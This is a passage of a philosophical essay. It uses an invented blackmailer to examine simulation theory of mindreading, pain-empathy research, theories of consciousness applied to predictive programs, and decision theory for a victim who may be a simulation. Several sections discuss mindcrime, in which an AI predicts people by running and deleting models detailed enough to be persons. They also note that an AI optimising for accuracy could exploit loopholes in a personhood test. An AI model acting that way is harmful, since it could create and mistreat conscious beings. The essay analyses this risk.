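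This is evidence against the simulation view, but some observers named absurdly high prices, which makes the averages hard to interpret. When the researchers left those prices out, the predictions differed by $1.15 in the right direction, compared with $4.69 for the real participants, so the observers may have picked up a little of the effect. Simulation theorists could also reply that the observers had the wrong inputs, because watching a man pick a ticket doesn't feel like picking one. But if an observer can't get the right inputs by watching someone decide, a blackmailer who only has a conversation to go on is unlikely to get them either.

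The ticket effect is a weaker objection to Heal's narrower theory. Choosing a ticket gives nobody a good reason to value it more, so she wouldn't expect people to predict the effect by simulation. Even Nichols and colleagues find simulation plausible for some predictions. The observers also predicted how the man would judge 15 sentences, and were right 84% of the time. They could do this by judging whether each sentence sounded right to them.

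Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with threats, although it wouldn't be hard to design. Suppose people give in more readily when they can choose which day they pay. A blackmailer who simulates, and who has the same quirk, should foresee this without anybody telling her, while one who relies on rules would have to learn it first.

### Feeling someone else's pain

Simulation theorists also think that people simulate feelings, often automatically. In a 2003 brain-imaging experiment, the same small region of the left anterior insula was active when people smelled something foul and when they watched videos of disgusted faces. On Goldman's account, a person who sees a disgusted face feels faint disgust, recognises it, and attributes it to the other person. If fear works in the same way, a blackmailer might detect her victim's fear by feeling some of it herself.

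Most of the research has been about pain, partly because experimenters can control it with electric shocks. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) say in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* that for many years neuroscientists generally agreed that feeling pain and seeing somebody else in pain activate the same brain regions. But each region contains many nerve cells, so the two experiences could activate different cells in the same region. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) therefore looked at finer patterns of activity within the regions. They found one pattern that predicted how much pain people felt and another that predicted how much pain they thought somebody else was in, but neither pattern predicted both.

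Li and colleagues suspected that the answer differs from person to person, since up to a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see someone hurt. They recruited 40 students who reported this and 25 who didn't. In the scanner, each student received shocks on some trials and saw signals on others that the experimenter was receiving them, though she never did. The researchers then used a computer program to identify from the brain activity whose shock it was. The program was less accurate for the students who reported feeling other people's pain, which suggests that their brains respond more similarly in the two cases. Average activity in the usual pain regions didn't differ between the groups.

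Deliberately simulating another person's pain is more like imagining pain than watching it. In *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, Sun, Petre and colleagues (2026) scanned nine people for more than seven hours each while they felt or imagined pain at eight places on the body. Imagined pain activated some of the regions that process real pain, and the two shared activity patterns across much of the brain. But no region reliably reproduced the pattern specific to real pain at a particular place when people imagined pain there. The sample was small, although the long scans gave the researchers unusually detailed data on each person.

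*Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026) reports that 54 participants showed similar patterns of activity in the right anterior insula when they fearfully expected pain and when they watched somebody else expect it. Fearing pain is closer to a blackmail victim's state than feeling a shock to the hand is. However, the similarity might reflect something more general than fear, such as being tense or upset, and critics have raised the same doubt about the pain studies.

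### Changing the observer's own pain

Brain scans can show that two kinds of activity resemble each other, but not that one depends on the other. A group in Vienna therefore tested whether reducing people's own pain also reduced their empathy for pain. In studies published in 2015, the group gave participants a dummy pill and told them it was a strong painkiller. Those who felt less pain as a result also responded less to another person's pain. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, removed both effects.

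These results fit the simulation view well, but not every study has replicated them. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, used pictures of injuries instead of a person receiving shocks and found no reduction specific to the brain's processing of bodily sensation. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study in Beijing, also used pictures but found less activity in the posterior insula, a region involved in bodily sensation. It included only people who responded to placebos, so its result may not apply to everyone.

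A dummy painkiller also changes what people believe, and those beliefs might affect their ratings directly. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to avoid this by giving 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and telling them that both pills would improve the scanner's signal. The researchers expected naltrexone to make the participants' own shocks more painful and other people's shocks more upsetting to watch. Instead, both ratings went down. The participants' estimates of how much pain the other person was in didn't change significantly.

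The two ratings fell together, which gives some support to the idea that they share a mechanism. But the effect was small and in the opposite direction to the prediction, so it needs repeating, and a technical fault left the researchers without usable brain scans. Braunstein and colleagues also acknowledge that other laboratories have yet to replicate the 2015 studies.

An estimate of how frightened her victim is matters more to a blackmailer than her own distress at seeing it. If the Vienna result holds, a drug can change how bad it feels to watch someone suffer without clearly changing the viewer's estimate of how much that person is suffering. None of these experiments asked anyone to predict a choice.

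### Whose fear is it?

Suppose that the blackmailer does simulate her victim, and briefly feels afraid as she imagines being threatened. The simulation view can explain this without a second subject, because her own mind is working on pretend inputs and the fear is hers. In Gordon's version she imagines being the victim, but she is still the only subject, just as an actor playing Hamlet is still one person.

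*Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, an essay on LessWrong by someone who used to write fiction, argues for the opposite conclusion. By a mental model the writer means whatever in a brain generates the behaviour of a character. The essay first suggests that conscious experience may simply be data and the way a brain uses it. The writer's characters had something like emotions and beliefs, some limited sensory information, and a way of working out what to do next. The writer then looks for anything essential that they lacked:

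- They had very little sensory information, but blind and deaf people are still people, and so, presumably, would be someone with no senses who received facts directly through a neural implant.
- They existed in fits and starts, because the writer skipped and replayed scenes. But a simulated human being would still be a person if the computer sometimes skipped ahead.
- They might behave as no human would, but so might conscious aliens.
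- They ran in the writer's brain, but if an AI simulated a human being, nobody would say that the human being was the AI.

The writer could also hold long, coherent conversations with these characters, and finds it alarming that nothing essential to being a person has turned out to be missing from them. The essay doesn't claim to prove that they were people, but argues that anyone who denies it should now give a reason. On this view, someone who permanently stops imagining such a character kills it. The writer has given up creating detailed models of people, and reports that this has made it harder to understand others. One person's report can't settle how mindreading works, but a simulation theorist would expect this result.

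The list of missing ingredients is weaker than it looks because the blind person and the interrupted simulation both start out as complete human minds and then lose something. A mind can survive each loss, but this doesn't show that a character who never had a complete mind has a mind. The conversations don't show it either, because the writer could be using their own intelligence to supply both sides.

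Several readers objected that they had only one stream of experience. One of them feels happy when imagining someone happy, and can't be sad while a character is cheerful. If there were two minds, this reader would expect the other one to mishear things, lose track of the conversation, sometimes refuse to talk, and have changed after a week apart. Instead, the characters continue exactly where they left off. The reader is inclined to count a robot as one person, not eleven, if it can run only one personality at a time and carries ten more on drives in its backpack.

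The essay's author replied that sharing a brain can't be enough to make two minds one. If a drug gave someone enough memory to simulate a human being in their head, molecule by molecule, the author thinks the simulated human would have experiences that the person doing the calculation wouldn't feel. The reader accepted that this was possible, but said that human brains lack the capacity and that imagining a character means temporarily becoming that character. The author claims to have imagined characters in something like pain without feeling any. Another reader thought that the faint feeling a writer notices is the only pain that exists.

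The first reader seems right about ordinary imagination. The molecule-by-molecule case shows at most that a mind far more capable than any human's could contain another mind. A blackmailer who pictures her victim for a few seconds uses her own capacity for fear rather than calculating his molecules. That makes it more plausible that someone feels something, but also that she is the one feeling it. One commenter instead takes this shared machinery to suggest that, if a person's ordinary self is itself a kind of character the brain plays, an imagined character might be a similar being with less experience and no control over the body. This possibility depends on a disputed view of what a self is.

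Another commenter thinks that most mental models are more like a simple text generator trained on somebody's writing than like an emulation of their brain. Such a generator can produce sentences about feelings because a person once had the feelings and wrote about them. The commenter thinks tulpas, imagined companions that some people deliberately cultivate, may be an exception. The essay's author also limits the claim to detailed models, and a blackmailer's passing thought about how a stranger will react is much less detailed than a character in a novel.

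### A learned link

The blackmailer may not need to imagine anything. If she has learned from past cases that people with restless hands will pay, she can apply that rule without any knowledge of minds and without using her own decision-making to simulate her victim's. The program that counted students' gestures made its predictions without either.

A predictor may still use simulation when the rule has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a boy, Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone who knows this can infer, without simulating him, that he is happy when he has just found one. But people also recognise unusual situations in which finding a dollar would upset him, and they may do so by imagining themselves in his place. If a target has just come in from the snow, the blackmailer should ignore his trembling hands, and she could use a second rule about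 cold weather to do so. But if his hands shake while he mentions that his sister is a detective, she probably has no past cases to go by and may have to think about what he would do.

She might also have first arrived at the rule by simulation. Perhaps she imagined someone threatening her, felt afraid, and noticed that she would pay. But she doesn't have to repeat this with each new target, just as someone who has worked out that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't have to multiply it again. And even that first time, she was simulating herself, not any of the people she later threatened.

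## Which models of a person could be conscious

When a blackmailer imagines her victim's fear, any fear that results is probably her own. But a computer, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings of its own. So if she has a computer predict the victim's behaviour and something is afraid while the program runs, the forecast has created a new conscious subject. Whether this could happen depends on what the program does and on which theory of consciousness is true.

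### Four programs that predict the same payment

Suppose the blackmailer can choose between four programs, all of which predict that a particular victim will pay.

The *one-line rule* stores a single instruction, "if nervous, predict payment". The user types in whether the victim looked nervous, and the rule returns one of two answers. It keeps no record of the victim afterwards.

The *video classifier* stores a long list of numbers. Its makers adjusted these numbers, using recordings of earlier targets, until the program's answers matched what those people did. The program measures things like eyebrow movements in a new recording and combines the measurements into a score, with a high score meaning "will pay". Nothing in the program represents the secret, the money or the victim's wish to keep them.

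The *belief-desire model* does represent these things. It might record that the victim would give $3,000 to keep his secret, and that he thinks exposure is 90% likely if he refuses to pay $1,000 and 20% likely if he pays. Refusing would then cost him $2,700 on average and paying would cost him $1,600, so the model predicts that he will pay. A more elaborate version could represent thousands of his beliefs, including beliefs about what his wife believes.

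The *neuron-level emulation* stores the state of every neuron in the victim's brain, the strength of every connection between them, and equations for how neurons affect one another. It gives the simulated brain the sights and sounds of a threat, calculates the state of every neuron a fraction of a second later, and repeats this until the brain sends the commands for saying "I'll pay". Nobody can build this for a human brain yet.

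### Matching the answers or matching the steps

Functionalists think that a mind depends on what its states do, but they disagree about how closely a system has to match a brain to have the same mental properties. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes coarse-grained, or "input-output", functionalists as those who think it is enough to have the same input-output properties as the brain, whatever happens in between. The inputs are those that reach the brain's sensory neurons, and the outputs are those that leave through its motor neurons. Fine-grained functionalists think that the wiring in between matters too, down to the processing in individual neurons. Pelczar defends a coarse-grained version but describes the fine-grained one as the dominant view.

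Coarse functionalism requires a system to match a brain's responses across all possible inputs, including jokes, cold weather and the smell of toast. The one-line rule falls far short of this, even though it and the victim both give the answer "pay". Naive functionalism requires only a dependable link to one choice. The classifier is also nowhere near a full match, and an ordinary belief-desire model matches only a few of the victim's decisions. Pelczar allows for degrees, however, because he thinks systems with similar input-output properties have correspondingly similar minds. A belief-desire model that reproduced more of what the victim would say and do would therefore come closer to having a mind like his, and an accurate emulation would have such a mind.

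Only one of the four programs, the emulation, has a good chance of qualifying on the fine version. The belief-desire model reaches its answer by comparing $2,700 with $1,600, which is nothing like the activity of billions of neurons. An artificial brain can qualify if it has the same organisation as a natural one. Someone might object that an ordinary computer updates the simulated neurons a few at a time, while real neurons all work at once. Functionalists can reply that each simulated neuron's state still depends on the others in the right way.

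### A machine that looks up every answer

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an imaginary machine meant to show that producing the right answers isn't enough for a mind. Programmers go through every conversation that people could type in an hour and store those in which one party's replies all make sense. The number of conversations is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

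If its programmers did their work well, the machine can discuss any topic for an hour. Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of and stored every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant only to people who don't know that he is using each one's moves against the other.

A table like this could also be a perfect predictor. It would list everything the blackmailer might say to her victim, with his replies. Block mentions that programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of a particular person, such as his imaginary Aunt Bertha, to work out that person's replies. If they worked out the victim's replies by running a detailed emulation of him, and the emulation was conscious, its experiences would have occurred while they were writing the table, and looking up a reply later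 needn't cause any more.

Block's paper is mostly about intelligence (by which he means having thought or reason), not consciousness. But he says the machine has no mental states at all. If he is right, its perfect answers don't show that it feels anything.

Block considers the objection that the machine would be too large to build. By a rough estimate, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Another objection is that he is prejudiced against minds that work differently from ours. He denies this, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they processed information differently, whereas he objects to the machine because it hardly processes information at all.

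Daniel Dennett proposed adding the condition that an intelligent system must give sensible answers without an exponentially growing search. Block points out that Dennett thereby concedes Block's main claim, because the condition is about what goes on inside the machine.

Coarse functionalists reply more directly that the machine has a mind. Pelczar describes a version that controls a human body. A computer replaces the brain and receives signals from the body's senses. It looks up each pattern of signals in the first column of a spreadsheet, sends the muscles the commands in the second column, and opens the next spreadsheet, whose number is in the third. The body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain. On the coarse view, the computer believes whatever the brain would have believed.

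Pelczar thinks the spreadsheet is also conscious, and supports this with a version of David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In the original, a switch alternates between part of someone's brain and a silicon replacement with the same organisation. If their experience changed with the switch, red might keep turning into blue in front of them without their noticing, which seems absurd. The argument is strong for replacements that preserve the brain's internal steps, but it is harder to apply to a spreadsheet, because a critic can say that noticing is one of the steps the spreadsheet leaves out.

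Block also discussed machines more like the blackmailer's two elaborate programs. One calculates the states of a person's neurons, and another uses some future theory of psychology to calculate the states of their psychological mechanisms. Either could control a robot that behaved as the person would, but Block suspects that neither thinks. He asks readers to imagine replacing the psychological program with a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing somebody's mind. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the man receives a description of the sounds, works out that the person in the manual would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot produce it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. The belief-desire model likewise handles a *description* of the victim's wish to keep his secret, and it isn't obvious that anything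 in the model wishes for anything.

Block admits that this is only part of an argument and that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a human brain would see molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block accepts that some machines run by little men would be intelligent, and says that what matters is whether the causal relations among their states match those among ours. The emulation seems more likely to meet this condition than a manual, although Block counted his neuron simulator among the machines that arguably don't think.

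### Four more theories

Supporters of *global neuronal workspace theory* think that information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The one-line rule has no other processes to broadcast to. The classifier turns its measurements into a score that no other process uses. A large belief-desire model might qualify as conscious if its beliefs competed for a place in a shared store that planning, memory and speech could all read. An accurate emulation would reproduce the victim's broadcasting, so it should qualify unless only living tissue can form a workspace.

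On *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the person who has it also represents themselves as having it. A man's fear, for example, becomes conscious when he represents himself as afraid. The rule and the classifier don't represent their own states. The belief-desire model is harder to judge. If it records that the victim is afraid, it represents his state, not its own. A richer model might contain one entry that functions as fear and another that tracks the first, but someone who agrees with Block could still say that both are only descriptions. The emulation would include whatever self-monitoring the victim's brain does.

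*Integrated information theory* starts from the physical system, not from what it computes. Its supporters ask how much of a network's influence on itself would disappear if somebody cut the network into separate parts, and they call this quantity phi. Two unconnected networks have zero phi as a pair, because cutting them apart changes nothing. On this theory, the conscious system is the one in which phi is at a maximum.

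This means that the program a computer runs hardly affects whether it is conscious. A computer that switches from a brain emulation to a spreadsheet still has the same transistors with the same few connections. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch accept that a digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. A machine whose physical parts influenced one another as neurons do might be conscious.

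John Searle also denied that running a program is enough for consciousness, but for another reason. He thought that brains cause consciousness through biological processes, and that a simulated brain needn't feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He allowed that something other than a brain might be conscious, but it would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, which he thought a program doesn't supply.

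A stricter view, which Pelczar calls "organicism" and attributes to Block's recent work, is that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to a human one. Block argued in 2022 that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly through electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. This is a reason to take biology seriously, but all those systems also evolved on Earth, and few people would conclude that consciousness requires evolving on Earth.

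A dagger in this table marks a verdict inferred from a theory's condition. The other verdicts follow directly from what the theory's supporters have said about machines of that kind.

| Theory | One-line rule | Video classifier | Belief-desire model | Neuron-level emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse functionalism | No† | No† | Only if it matched nearly everything the victim does† | Yes |
| Fine functionalism | No† | No† | Probably not† | Probably† |
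| Global workspace | No† | No† | Only if it had a workspace† | Probably† |
| Higher-order theories | No† | No† | Only if it represented its own states† | Probably† |
| Integrated information | No† | No† | No, on an ordinary computer† | Almost no experience, on an ordinary computer |
| Searle's biological view | No† | No† | No† | No |

The theories agree about the rule and the classifier, so a blackmailer who uses either can be fairly confident that she isn't frightening a model. They disagree about the emulation, with four in favour of its being conscious and two against. This doesn't amount to a two-thirds chance that it is conscious, because the theories aren't equally probable and some of them share assumptions.

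### Testing two theories against each other

Experiments might rule out some theories of consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested two theories on 256 people. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the brain.

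Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw, with a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the electrode data, prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, compared with more than 95% at the back of the brain. But it didn't show *which* face or object the person was seeing, and there was little sign of which way a face was turned. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect them.

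Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and in synchrony, for as long as the picture was visible. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes there did track how long the picture stayed on the screen. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still there, and the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony. They may have missed the synchrony, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that this prediction concerned.

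Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They note that some of the results also count against the higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. Workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

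The blackmailer can't learn from the experiment whether an emulation would be conscious. The experiment tested predictions about where and when activity occurs in a human brain. If a prediction fails, a theorist can change the brain areas and keep the central idea about broadcasting or integration. Whether the theory counts a computer as conscious depends on that central idea. Even if both theories were right about brains, we might still not know whether a program can meet their conditions.

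### Harm inside the predictor

*Mindcrime* is Nick Bostrom's name for the mistreatment of computational processes that matter morally. The standard example is an AI that predicts people's behaviour by running models detailed enough to be people, then deletes the models. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, adds that hurting such a model is wrong even if it isn't the same person as the one it was modelled on.

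The number of models could far exceed the number of people, because a predictor might model many versions of a victim to cover the different things he might believe. If the blackmailer ran 1,000 versions of each of her 100 targets, and each version faced a threat for ten minutes, the models would spend nearly two years under threat in total. She threatened only 55 people when she used the nervousness rule. Even if there were just a 1% chance that the models were conscious, the expected number of conscious, frightened models would be 1,000. They might not all matter as much as a human being, but anyone who ignored them would need a reason.

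Arbital's entry calls mindcrime a potential disaster orders of magnitude larger than the Holocaust, but not an astronomical one, because humanity would still have its future. *Malignant AI failure mode*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it as one of Bostrom's three types of AI failure that result in existential catastrophe. The difference matters when deciding how much progress to give up to prevent mindcrime.

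One proposal is to store models instead of deleting them, and to keep them happy while they run. Storing them might address the worry that deletion kills them. But the blackmailer couldn't keep her models happy, because she has to threaten them to get a forecast.

### A test that may answer "don't know"

A programmer may have to decide whether to run a model long before anyone has a complete theory of consciousness. Yudkowsky, who thinks the most accurate model of a person may itself be a person, proposed a more limited test. *Nonperson predicate* explains that the test gives one of two answers, "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may answer "Don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never answer "Definitely not a person" about a program that is a person.

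Programmers could use several such tests and run a model as soon as any one of them cleared it as not conscious. The tests must also clear some models that can predict behaviour, because a test that cleared only rocks would never make a mistake but would not help anyone build a predictor.

The one-line rule should be easy to rule out as a person, even without knowing what consciousness is. A test could rule out every program that reads one yes-or-no input, performs fewer than ten operations and keeps nothing in memory afterwards. Such a program is too simple to match a brain's responses, run a global workspace or represent its own states. On integrated information theory and Searle's view, it wouldn't create a mind anyway.

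A small classifier, such as the one that counted students' gestures, could pass a slightly more lenient test. A very large classifier would need closer inspection, because we couldn't tell from its size alone what it was doing. Its makers might be able to prove that information only moves forward, from the video to the score, which would rule out much of what the theories require.

The belief-desire model is the first difficult case. The version that compared $2,700 with $1,600 is little more worrying than a calculator. But its makers could keep adding memories, moods, an inner monologue and beliefs about its own fear, and it isn't obvious where they should stop. A test that ruled out consciousness in every belief-desire model would rule it out in even the richest ones.

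Ruling out consciousness in a whole category of programs is risky, even if the category sounds harmless. Arbital's entry gives the example of programs that calculate how objects move under gravity. A large enough system of moving objects could work as a computer, and that computer could run a model of a person. The same risk applies to any category flexible enough to contain every possible computation.

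Loopholes in a test for simulated people are more dangerous when an AI is searching for accuracy. Suppose the test forbids obvious simulations of people, and the AI looks for the most accurate model that the test allows. If the most accurate model of a person is itself a person, the AI may well choose a model that the test has wrongly cleared. An engineer who picked a permitted model at random would be much less likely to choose one of these.

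Block's stored table causes a different problem because fine-grained functionalists would clear it and coarse functionalists would not. The test must never clear a person, so its designers can't assume that the coarse view is false, and it should probably return "Don't know". The same caution applies to an emulation on an ordinary computer, even though supporters of integrated information theory would expect it to feel almost nothing.

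The test also mustn't create a conscious model. Running a model and asking whether it feels conscious could harm it. A commenter on Arbital's entry adds that even analysing a complicated program without running it might create a person. Yudkowsky worries that an AI couldn't learn what people mean by "person" in enough detail without modelling people.

Another commenter doubts this, arguing that an AI might recognise the worst cases without perfectly understanding anyone's views on consciousness, and could avoid borderline cases or ask a human about them. This seems plausible for cases like a full emulation of a frightened man, which almost anyone would flag, but it is less reassuring for models that nobody recognises as borderline.

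Even a perfect test for nonpersons might not rule out suffering. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that personhood may be a matter of degree, and pointed out that people care about dogs, though less than about humans. An emulated dog might pass the test and still feel pain. A blackmailer who wants to be sure that she isn't hurting her models therefore needs a stricter test, one that detects experience of any kind.

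Arbital's entry suggests another solution, which is to build an AI that models minds only with a narrow class of models that its makers are confident aren't sentient. The blackmailer who relies on restless hands already works like this, although in the invented example she earns only half of what a perfect predictor would.

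## What the victim can conclude from having been predicted

A man who hears the blackmailer's threat knows she expected him to pay. Whether this gives him a reason to refuse depends partly on how she predicted it.

### A victim who might be the simulation

Causal decision theorists take both of Newcomb's boxes because nothing they do now can change what the boxes contain. Neal agrees with them about predictors who sort people into categories, but not about a predictor who runs a conscious simulation of the participant. The simulated participant has the same experience of standing in front of two boxes as the real one, so neither can tell which he is. If he is the simulation, he chooses before the predictor fills the real box, and his choice determines what goes into it.

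Neal works out what the causal theory recommends to someone who gives even odds to being real or simulated. If he is real, taking one box costs him $1,000, whatever the other box contains. If he is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. On average, taking one box therefore gains

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box here. For a near-perfect predictor, the evidential calculation gives a gain of almost $999,000. The causal calculation gives half that because it includes the effect of only one of the two decisions, one made by the real participant and the other by the simulated one.

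The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose paying costs the victim $1,000 and exposure would be as bad for him as losing $1,500. The blackmailer simulates him once and threatens the real victim only if the simulation pays.

| What the original loses | If the victim is the original | If the victim is the simulation | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
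| Victim refuses | $1,500 | $0 | $750 |

A victim who is certain he is the original saves $500 by paying, but one who thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation should expect to save $250 by refusing. He doesn't need functional decision theory to conclude this, because a simulation's refusal causes, in the ordinary sense, the blackmailer to leave the original alone.

The table is based on the assumption that the victim cares about the original's money even if he is the simulation. If he didn't, he could ignore the simulation column and pay. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the victim is never sure that he isn't the original. Neal also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about himself as he is now would have no reason to care about his own future.

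The table also assumes that the original would pay if threatened. If he would refuse instead, a simulation that paid would cost him $1,500. The case for refusing would then be stronger, because the average loss would be $750 from refusing and $1,250 from paying.

Running more simulations can weaken the victim's case for refusing. Suppose the blackmailer runs three and goes with the majority. The victim might put his chance of being a simulation at three in four, but his refusal changes her forecast only if the other two simulations disagree with each other. If he expects both of them to pay, he can't prevent the threat. Refusing would only risk an extra $500 loss if he is the original, so the causal theory tells him to pay.

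Neal analyses three simulations in Newcomb's problem and finds that a participant does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%. This is worth only eight cents more than always taking one box, but he thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make the same choice, since they can gain from choosing differently.

### How likely is he to be the simulation?

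If paying costs the victim $1,000 and exposure costs $1,500, refusing is better when the victim's chance of being the simulation is above one in three. Neal's even odds of being the simulation are natural in Newcomb's problem, where the real participant and the simulated one both face the boxes. In blackmail, the simulation always hears the threat, but the original hears it only if the simulation pays.

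Suppose the blackmailer runs one flawless simulation of each of her 100 targets, then threatens only the 50 who would pay. In total, 100 simulations and 50 real people hear a threat. A victim who knows only that he has heard a threat might put his chance of being a simulation at two in three, and expect to lose $500 by refusing. If he already knows that he is the sort of person who pays, that chance returns to one in two, because he and his simulation both hear the threat.

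He may also doubt that the simulation is conscious, since some theories hold that even a neuron-level emulation of a brain would feel almost nothing. A victim who feels afraid can't be a simulation that feels nothing. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that her simulations are conscious, and a 50% chance that he is one if they are, his chance of being one is 20%. Refusing would then cost him $1,200 on average, so he should pay. Neal accepts the general point. He thinks that an unconscious simulation should be treated like a predictor who uses categories, and that the participant should take both boxes.

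The argument also depends on the stakes. If the victim is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, refusing is better only if exposure would cost less than twice the payment. If exposure would cost $100,000, he should pay the $1,000 unless he is more than 99% sure that he is the simulation. Nobody can yet build a faithful simulation of a human brain, so a victim today has little reason to think he is one.

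In reply to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the LessWrong contributor dxu tried to reach a similar conclusion without a simulation. According to dxu, a blackmail victim might be real or merely hypothetical, and his decision whether to pay determines which. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Another critic thought that a person can be unsure what his mind is running on, but not whether he exists.

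The critics seem right. A conscious simulation exists and can wonder whether it is the original, but a merely hypothetical victim can't wonder about anything. Still, dxu's argument includes the more plausible claim that what happens to someone can depend on what they *would* do in a situation that never arises. For example, if a predictor gives a chess player $500 for being good enough to beat Garry Kasparov, the money depends on how she would play, even though no game takes place. Functional decision theorists think blackmail is like this.

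### Nervousness without a simulation

Suppose the blackmailer goes back to watching people's hands. She simulates nobody, so a victim who hears the threat is certainly the original. These are the losses among her 100 invented targets, if exposure again costs $1,500:

| | People threatened | Loss for each person threatened | Average loss in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who would pay | 40 | $1,000 | $800 |
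| 50 who would refuse | 15 | $1,500 | $450 |

Among the people she threatens, those who pay lose less than those who refuse, but across all 100 people, those who would refuse lose less because she threatens fewer of them. Neither comparison shows whether a particular man who trembles would have been better off if he had been someone who would refuse, because that depends on whether his hands would still have trembled.

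Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain the difference in *Functional Decision Theory* with an imaginary disease. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Like the gene in Newcomb's problem, the lesion doesn't depend on what anyone decides.

To show how a predictor differs from a lesion, they imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. The first, which would take effect before the prediction, would make her take one box. She would accept it because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. The second would stop her from smoking, and she would turn it down because it wouldn't reduce her risk of cancer.

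A blackmail victim can likewise ask whether his hands would have been steadier if he had committed, before meeting the blackmailer, never to pay. If he has always been a nervous man, they might not have been. In that case his trembling is like the lesion, and refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat, so he should pay according to both causal and functional decision theory.

But perhaps the victim trembled because he realised that he would pay. If so, a firm policy of refusing might have kept his hands still, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on his policy even though she has no copy of his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares count this kind of ordinary causal dependence as a special case of logical dependence.

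Suppose a policy of refusing would have lowered the man's chance of trembling from 80% to 30%, the rates in the invented example. Judged from before the meeting, his expected cost would have been $450 under that policy and $800 under a policy of paying. Refusing would still have been cheaper at any chance of trembling below about 53%. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses, even after hearing the threat.

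A causal decision theorist can accept these figures and agree that the victim should have become a refuser before the meeting. But now that the blackmailer has threatened him, paying saves him $500. Evidential decision theorists agree with the causal theorists here, because the victim already knows the forecast and can't learn anything more about it from his choice.

In practice, the victim probably won't know why he trembled. Neal thinks this kind of ignorance doesn't matter. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their diet, religion and favourite books. A predictor in the town is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it knows what people order in restaurants, or how well they bowl. A participant facing the two boxes can't work out which of these facts are connected with his choice, or how. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both gets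 him $1,000 more either way. By the same reasoning, the blackmail victim should pay, regardless of what made his hands shake.

Functional decision theorists can agree about the bowling scores. They would object if the man trembled because of his policy, since they think the best policy should also guide what he does after the threat. Neal assumes that only the effects of the present act count, so his argument can't settle this disagreement.

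### The emperor and the bear

In a story from the same debate, an emperor enjoys watching his pet bear chase people through a forest. A captive can't outrun the bear but has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around the trees. The emperor doesn't want to set the bear on people who won't run, because that spoils its training. So the captive shouts that he will stand still and bare his throat if the bear comes. The emperor can read microexpressions, the brief facial movements that may reveal a feeling, with 99% accuracy. He studies the captive through a spyglass and replies that he doesn't believe him, but would have let him go if it had been true. Then he opens the cage.

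Critics of functional decision theory say the captive should run. The bear is already out, and standing still can't put it back in the cage. Running gives him a 25% chance of survival and standing still gives him none.

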